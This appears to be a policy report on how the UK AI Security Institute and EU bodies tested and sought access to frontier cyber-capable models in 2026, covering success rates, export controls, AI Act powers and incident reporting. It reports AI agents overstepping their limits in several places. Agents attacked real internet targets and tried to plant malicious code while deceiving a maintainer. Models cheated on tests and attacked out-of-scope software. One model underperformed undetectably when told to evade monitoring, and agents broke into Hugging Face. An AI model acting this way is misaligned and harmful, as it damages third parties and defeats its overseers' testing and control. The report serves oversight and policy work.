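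AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview in May. The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 put the figure at 2 of 10.

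These success rates depend on how many tokens the model can use, as well as on the model itself. AISI limited each attempt in April to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could get further with the same model.

The Last Ones range had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access. It said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and that it would build harder ones.

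Because AISI repeats its tests on each new model, it can also measure the pace of change. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The AI Office could not easily derive such a trend from its Model Reports, because each developer largely chooses its own tests.

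### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are few. A model that would succeed 30% of the time over thousands of attempts will often succeed twice or four times in ten. If p is this long-run success rate and the attempts do not influence one another, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

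| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (later version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (first report), The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (May), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

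The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of an improvement. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. An improvement is still likely, because the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not.

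The same caution applies to small differences on the short tasks. AISI's report on GPT-5.5 gave that model 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. But AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, higher than GPT-5.5's score. The two reports may not have used exactly the same tasks, and either way the gap between the models is too small to rank them.

One success in ten attempts is enough to prove that an attack is possible. Ten attempts can also distinguish models whose performance differs widely, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. The average number of completed steps also helps, because it includes partial progress that a count of finished attacks leaves out.

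Ruling out a danger is much harder. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a long-run success rate of up to 31%. Attackers can also try again. At a 7% success rate, the lower end of the interval for the first version of Mythos Preview, twenty attempts would produce at least one success 77% of the time if no defender reacted to the failures.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) would need about 80 attempts to measure a rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points either way. These would cost about $13,000 in total, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. AISI can afford that, but time with the model may be scarcer. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough.

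### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, something it had not set out to measure. This happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

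AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack, and several they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. These mistakes only partly explain what happened, because some agents went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

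Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave in general. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent in one long sequence. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

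AISI learned of the incident quickly, and it did not need to ask a company for records because it had run the test itself. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It made the incident public on 4 August, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But nobody had been watching the evaluation live, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the agents three days after the behaviour began. If a developer had run the same test on its own premises, AISI would have had no right to hear about it.

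AISI has promised stricter controls on internet access, live monitoring and better checks that tasks are solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off, which is safer but less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access.

### Misbehaviour as the subject of a test

A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. It defined cheating as taking an action that was out of bounds or explicitly forbidden to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so evaluators have to examine what it did as well as count its successes.

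AISI then tested for misbehaviour directly by putting a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra through a security exercise in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers switched off. It published the results on 28 September. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If both models had the same number of runs, each had at least 48, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

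AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside them. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

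OpenAI's assessment was more reassuring. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday coding work, while AISI ran a hacking exercise without the usual filters. But an official who had only OpenAI's account would have thought Astra the safer model, and would not have known that in one situation it was more than four times as likely as Sol to carry out a forbidden attack. This is a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

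The Astra results also support a legal duty to report incidents. AISI concluded that information about earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how a model behaves. AISI can draw on its own incident and whatever developers choose to share. The AI Office receives incident reports by law, so if it had enough staff, it could build tests based on incidents that the public never hears about.

### Models that recognise a test

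AISI considers "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its Astra results. A model may behave differently if it detects signs that its environment is artificial, and it is hard to know in which direction. It might hold back because someone is likely to be checking, or go further because no real person can get hurt. The 29.2% figure could therefore be too low or too high as a guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. AISI had a similar difficulty after the July incident, when it could not establish how far the agent had treated its targets as fictional.

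It is difficult to build a sandbox that does not reveal who runs it. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

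Legal powers to demand documents do not avoid this problem, because a developer's safety report relies on the developer's own tests, which a model may also recognise. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its report on Astra. An official reading such a report may be worse placed than an outside tester, who can at least check the transcripts for signs that the model noticed the test.

The problem is smaller when a model passes a test of ability, because it cannot fake a break-in it is unable to carry out. However, a model can fail on purpose. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it makes poor results on a dangerous-capability test harder to trust.

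### Short windows and changing versions

Testers may have a model for only a week, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time for only three consecutive runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median pace. AISI can run many at once, but it cannot build another test like Zero Energy in a week, so it can mostly look for the dangers that its existing tests cover. Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that detecting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

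The model may also change after the test, as OpenAI pointed out about GPT-6.2 Astra. This only partly weakens AISI's result, because AISI wanted to know what the model could do without its safeguards. But the result does not show how hard it would be to get round the safeguards on the released version. AISI tests that separately by having its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, an improvement of roughly 40 times. That figure dates from December 2025, and a newly discovered method can quickly make such figures obsolete.

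### Inside the companies

AISI sees little of what developers do with their models internally. It reported in July 2026 that it had tested the systems some frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. Testing a monitor does not give AISI access to everything the monitor has caught, and AISI has no right to see logs of the agents working at a company or a list of the company's incidents.

The British government has begun looking for ways to fill this gap. Ministers are considering incident reporting that would also cover "near miss incidents", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which agents go out of control, but the funding alone does not entitle investigators to a developer's records.

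Outsiders also can't easily see how much developers change because of AISI's findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, and DSIT says that it works with companies to fix weaknesses before many people use a model. This is plausible, since companies would rather fix a weakness before a criminal finds it. But neither account links a particular change to a particular test. The stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra are weak evidence of AISI's influence, because OpenAI would have released the model with safeguards in any case.

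After the July incident, Anthropic said in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that it planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts. This could lead to changes in later models, but AISI cannot require any. If a developer releases a model unchanged after reading an alarming report, AISI can warn ministers and, as far as its agreement with the developer allows, the public.

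## Access to Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It decided to give access to selected partners rather than release the model to the public. Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, also for selected users only. AISI could only ask for access to these models. The European Commission could also only ask until 2 August, when it gained legal powers. The table shows what each body is publicly known to have received by the start of December 2026.

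| Model | AISI | AI Office | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it in April and May | No known access | No known access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Was testing it by July | No known access | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Not before release; no known access since | No known access | No access in September; none known since |

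### A preview for selected partners

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, it gave access to 12 American technology companies as core partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to another 40 organisations that it did not name. They were to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, cites AISI's tests as confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the model, while noting that sceptics could dismiss those claims as publicity.

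AISI published those tests the week after Anthropic's announcement, so it had probably received the model before the public knew of it. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack, which gave other governments an independent result. Narayan, the British AI minister, said that Britain had already acted on the findings but did not say how.

Most other European authorities had no such access. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learnt something about how the model worked, but had not been able to test it. According to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*, a spokesman for the Dutch agency said that the impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details. Gizmodo also inferred from Politico's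 report that some agencies had been given some kind of limited preview.

The AI Office was already in regular contact with Anthropic, which had signed the Code of Practice. But the Commission would not say whether those conversations covered Mythos, or whether the Office had access to it.

### The Commission asks, and OpenAI makes an offer

On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But she said that the Office had analysed Mythos and found "significant capabilities". Without the model, her staff must have relied on what Anthropic, AISI and others had reported about it.

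Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that thirty members of the European Parliament then wrote to Virkkunen at the Commission to call for ENISA to get access. One Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, wanted Europe to be able to check its own systems for weaknesses, according to NL Times. European officials could learn from AISI's published results how dangerous the model was, but anyone who wanted to know which flaws it would find in a particular hospital or bank had to run it there.

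Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He told the committee that companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair their own flaws, with some success.

OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads its work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a model that could find and exploit software flaws. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) identifies the model as a cyber version of GPT-5.5 and reports that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, governments and businesses, and providing briefings from its engineers. LaCasse describes the offer as still under discussion, so the Office may not have had the model by then.

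Developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic was reluctant because it wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. The AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a record of such work.

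OpenAI's offer suggests that a developer may be willing to give a regulator access to its model, at least when the developer presents the model as a tool for defence. But the White House's position on Mythos may have mattered more than the AI Office's reputation. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds, so a better-staffed AI Office might still have been refused.

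In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, citing unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg, describes the agency as joining Project Glasswing. Despite the headline, ENISA did not yet have a model to test. Negotiations over the type and scope of its access continued for months, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

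### Washington restricts exports

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general use. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology within the United States as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's staff. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls the order the first use of export controls directly on AI model weights.

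Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted about 100 companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5, according to Mills. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

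Even after the restrictions eased, foreign institutions did not know whether they would get Mythos 5, and Business Standard describes their access as "in limbo". Anthropic did not need a licence to give them access, but it was not obliged to do so, and after 18 days under export controls it had good reason to consult the US government first.

AISI got better access than most. Most of its staff are not US nationals, so the June order would have barred them from Mythos 5. Yet AISI was testing the model by late July, as the incident involving its agents revealed. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest AI.

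### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and for the first time AISI had not tested a major model before its launch. The Financial Times first reported this, citing unnamed British officials, and said that comparable American organisations had received access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that TNW had not verified the report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has since acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

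The reason for the limit is much less certain. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but Minval Politika, in its summary of the Financial Times report, adds that nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic said that the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. Its statement does not show who decided on the limit.

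AISI lost a chance to influence Anthropic's defences, as well as a chance to publish a score. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

AISI also had reason to want access to Mythos 5.1 because most of the unauthorised actions it had discovered in July came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's simulations suggested that the new version behaved better, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80%, but the company cautioned that these figures did not predict real-world behaviour. Without access to the model, AISI could not check whether the improvement also appeared in its own tests.

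Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, sending the model only to American testers may have made the testing less thorough. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, had expected something like it, since the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

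Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring such tests would help with models that companies sell in Britain. It would have been less effective for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States, unless Parliament had made testing such models a condition of selling others in Britain.

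The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* includes the full statement. The reply fairly answers the concern that American developers had abandoned AISI, but it does not answer Newton-Rex, because OpenAI had also provided its model voluntarily.

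### ENISA gets the older model

On 10 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, and Regnier said ENISA would not get access to it.

ENISA had waited about three months for Mythos 5 and five months since Anthropic first announced Mythos. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also given the agency an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. An inability to receive powerful models therefore does not fully explain ENISA's wait for Mythos.

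It is hard to judge how much ENISA could learn. TNW notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration the agency was testing. The agency would learn much less with the safeguards on. Techzine reports that Glasswing members may use the model only for defensive purposes. Defensive use suits an agency looking for flaws in European systems, but it may not cover tests of whether the model oversteps its instructions when it has the chance.

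Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission did not announce that it had used its power to examine models under Article 92 of the AI Act. TNW presents the access as an early example of the Act at work and mistakenly attributes the power to Article 55.

The threat of an order may have helped secure access. In May, before Anthropic made its offer, Regnier said the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began, LaCasse reports. ENISA started testing less than six weeks after those powers took effect. But the American restrictions had also eased by then, which could explain the timing too. The Commission has not said whether pressure was decisive.

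### The White House request and later models

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them.

The report relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

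The American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of Astra before its release does not necessarily contradict that, since OpenAI may have waited for an American review first. A request to wait is also milder than a ban. But if the review ends only when the model goes on sale, AISI cannot test the model during the period when its findings would be most useful to the developer.

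According to the subheading of *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but the article itself gives evidence only for the White House request. It is not publicly known whether AISI received Opus 5.5, before or after its release. Narayan gave an assurance in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but this did not establish whether those included Anthropic's.

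The only hint that AISI had seen more comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognised a test. It does not establish that those newer models included Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, or that AISI had received them from Anthropic.

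Nobody has publicly reported that the AI Office has had access to any Mythos model. According to ECO, when Virkkunen described the Office's dealings with Anthropic in November, she mentioned questions to the company about outside testing, monitoring and incidents, but not access to a model.

### Whether a lent model is "placed on the market"

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Most of the developer's duties begin then. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it on the market.

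A good deal supports her view. The partners Anthropic named in April were mainly American, and giving a company in California access to a model does not supply it to anyone in the EU. CMS adds that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's research exemption, since Project Glasswing was unlikely to count as testing in real-world conditions.

However, the Act's definition sets no minimum number of users and covers free supply, so giving a small group of partners free credits could meet it. Several Glasswing partners have offices in the EU. If Anthropic allowed engineers there to use Mythos in their work, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied the model for use in the EU. It could make the same argument about any European company among the 40 unnamed organisations.

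The research exemption is also open to challenge. Techzine reports that partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 critical software flaws in one month, and that Microsoft had built the model into its process for developing secure software. That looks more like ordinary use of a product than research on an unfinished one. Anthropic could reply that partners were helping it decide whether a wider release would be safe.

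The Commission has two further arguments, but neither is easy to prove. According to The Decoder, the EU's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. Anthropic's use of Mythos might meet that test if the company relied on the model to build services for European customers, but officials would need its internal records to show that the use was essential. The Act also applies in some cases where people use an AI system's output in the EU. CMS found it unclear whether this would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to break into computers there.

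On the facts publicly known in April, the Commission would have had a weak case without evidence of a user in the EU. Its case for Mythos 5 is stronger because Anthropic has supplied that model to an EU agency. But Anthropic could argue that lending a model to a public body for testing is not a commercial supply.

### Whether the Commission could have ordered access

If Mythos Preview was on the market before 2 August, Anthropic would have had the duties of a developer, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

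CMS noted that the Commission could already designate Mythos as a model with systemic risk, apparently without evaluating it first. CMS had little doubt that the model qualified but did not expect this step to be productive. Designation would have clarified Anthropic's duties without giving EU officials access to the model.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to order access to a model on the EU market. To learn about Mythos 5.1, it may not need to show that offering the model to selected partners puts it on that market. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, the generally available version, which blocks some work that Mythos 5.1 allows. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could order access to its weights and require Anthropic to remove restrictions that would hamper an evaluation. The Commission's experts could then learn much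 of what they would learn from Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic might object that this would be a way to obtain a product it had never offered in Europe. But the Act regulates models, whatever names a developer sells them under, and safeguards on a widely used model can fail. The June export order arose from a reported way around such safeguards. The Commission seems to have the better argument, though it has not made that argument publicly and no court has considered it.

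An access decision would still not protect the EU from a new American export order. If the US government again required a licence for foreign access, Anthropic might have to choose between breaking American law and risking a European fine. It could also switch the model off for everyone, as it did in June. The Commission could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model from the EU, but neither measure would let the Commission's experts test the model.

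## The July 2026 agent break-ins and the EU's information requests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Neither company had meant its models to attack real targets.

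The Commission's enforcement powers took effect three days after Anthropic's announcement. What the Commission had learned about these incidents by December is the best evidence so far of how well those powers work.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It worked out that an AI agent was responsible and alerted the authorities before anyone had identified the agent's developer, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reports.

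According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. A duty to report could not have led OpenAI to report the attack before 20 July unless it had also monitored its agents more closely.

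Apparently prompted by the news from OpenAI, Anthropic went back through more than 140,000 evaluation runs and identified three incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April. If an official had asked Anthropic in June for a list of such incidents, the company could honestly have replied that it knew of none, although its logs contained the evidence.

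### What developers have to report

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. A malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
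- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
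| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI learned of its part on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI disclosed its part publicly at about that time and had informed the Commission beforehand, so it probably met the deadline or came close. But these deadlines give developers no reason to discover incidents sooner, because they run only from when a developer learns of an incident. The duty to track incidents is meant to prevent wilful ignorance, though the Commission would have to prove that a developer's monitoring fell short.

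The deadlines also apply only to signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed by the end of July. Yet when Virkkunen spoke to the EU's scientific experts on 9 October about agents that had got out of control, those she named included Meta, Google DeepMind and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico. Meta has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow, and an outside evaluator that develops no models has no duty under Article 55.

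Incidents that do no obvious harm can fall outside the rules. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about a German wiki its agents had hijacked, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. It is not publicly known which duty OpenAI filed it under. TNW points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something its developer never intended but there are no concrete consequences.

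That is a serious gap, because a harmless escape can give regulators the same warning as a damaging one. OpenAI has voluntarily filled part of it. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the company published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But OpenAI can change its framework at any time, and other developers don't have to adopt it.

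### The first letters, in August

On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public. One official said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express. In OpenAI's case, the Commission learned early only who was responsible, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe's response had been "silence".

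Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, says the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, and 29 August was a Saturday. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the Commission's plans on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

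The letters came in two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked:

- how much access they gave outside evaluators;
- what they did with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitored the use of a model after its release.

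The other set concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

It is not clear how many developers received the safety questions. Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 companies received the copyright letters, while MLex and The Star give the same figure for all the letters combined. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it had been in close contact with some for months.

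At first the Commission would not name the recipients. In early September it confirmed that it had recently been in touch with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but did not confirm whether it had sent them formal requests, according to Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. On 9 October the German press agency dpa published an interview, carried by Rhein-Zeitung (2026), in which Virkkunen named both companies as recipients, along with several Chinese firms she did not identify.

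Press reports mostly presented the letters as a response to the break-ins. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), for example, quotes a spokesman as saying it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The break-ins surely made the safety questions more urgent. But the topics Virkkunen listed concern a developer's general practices, and a company could have answered questions about them fully without mentioning any incident. The Commission did not ask for the number of incidents until November.

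### How binding the letters were

Rhein-Zeitung describes the August letters as binding, and Hardwareluxx said in its account that their legal form was not public.

The most specific evidence is the heading that Mätzler reports, "Simple request for information". This is consistent with the description of the letters as binding, since Article 91 makes no exception for simple requests. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a developer ignores the first. The developer risks a fine for silence only after the second request. This resembles the rules for AI systems, under which the Commission can follow a simple request with a formal decision. The Commission may well do the same with models, although Article 91 does not require it.

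So the letters did not open a formal investigation, though some outlets reported one. Punto Informatico wrote that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and, on the advice of its scientific experts, had sent them questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August letters covered those topics, but they went out more than six weeks before the experts met on 9 October, so the article probably merges the letters with the meeting. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of an investigation as something the Commission could open.

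### The questions of 6 November

The Commission's second set of questions, on 6 November, went only to OpenAI and Anthropic and dealt directly with the incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had occurred and which models had been involved, ECO reports. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Another question concerned reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

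The legal form of these questions is not public. Virkkunen described them to journalists only as more questions, so the AI Office may have sent them as a follow-up to its August request or as an informal inquiry. The form matters because the Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers only if they were given in response to a formal request.

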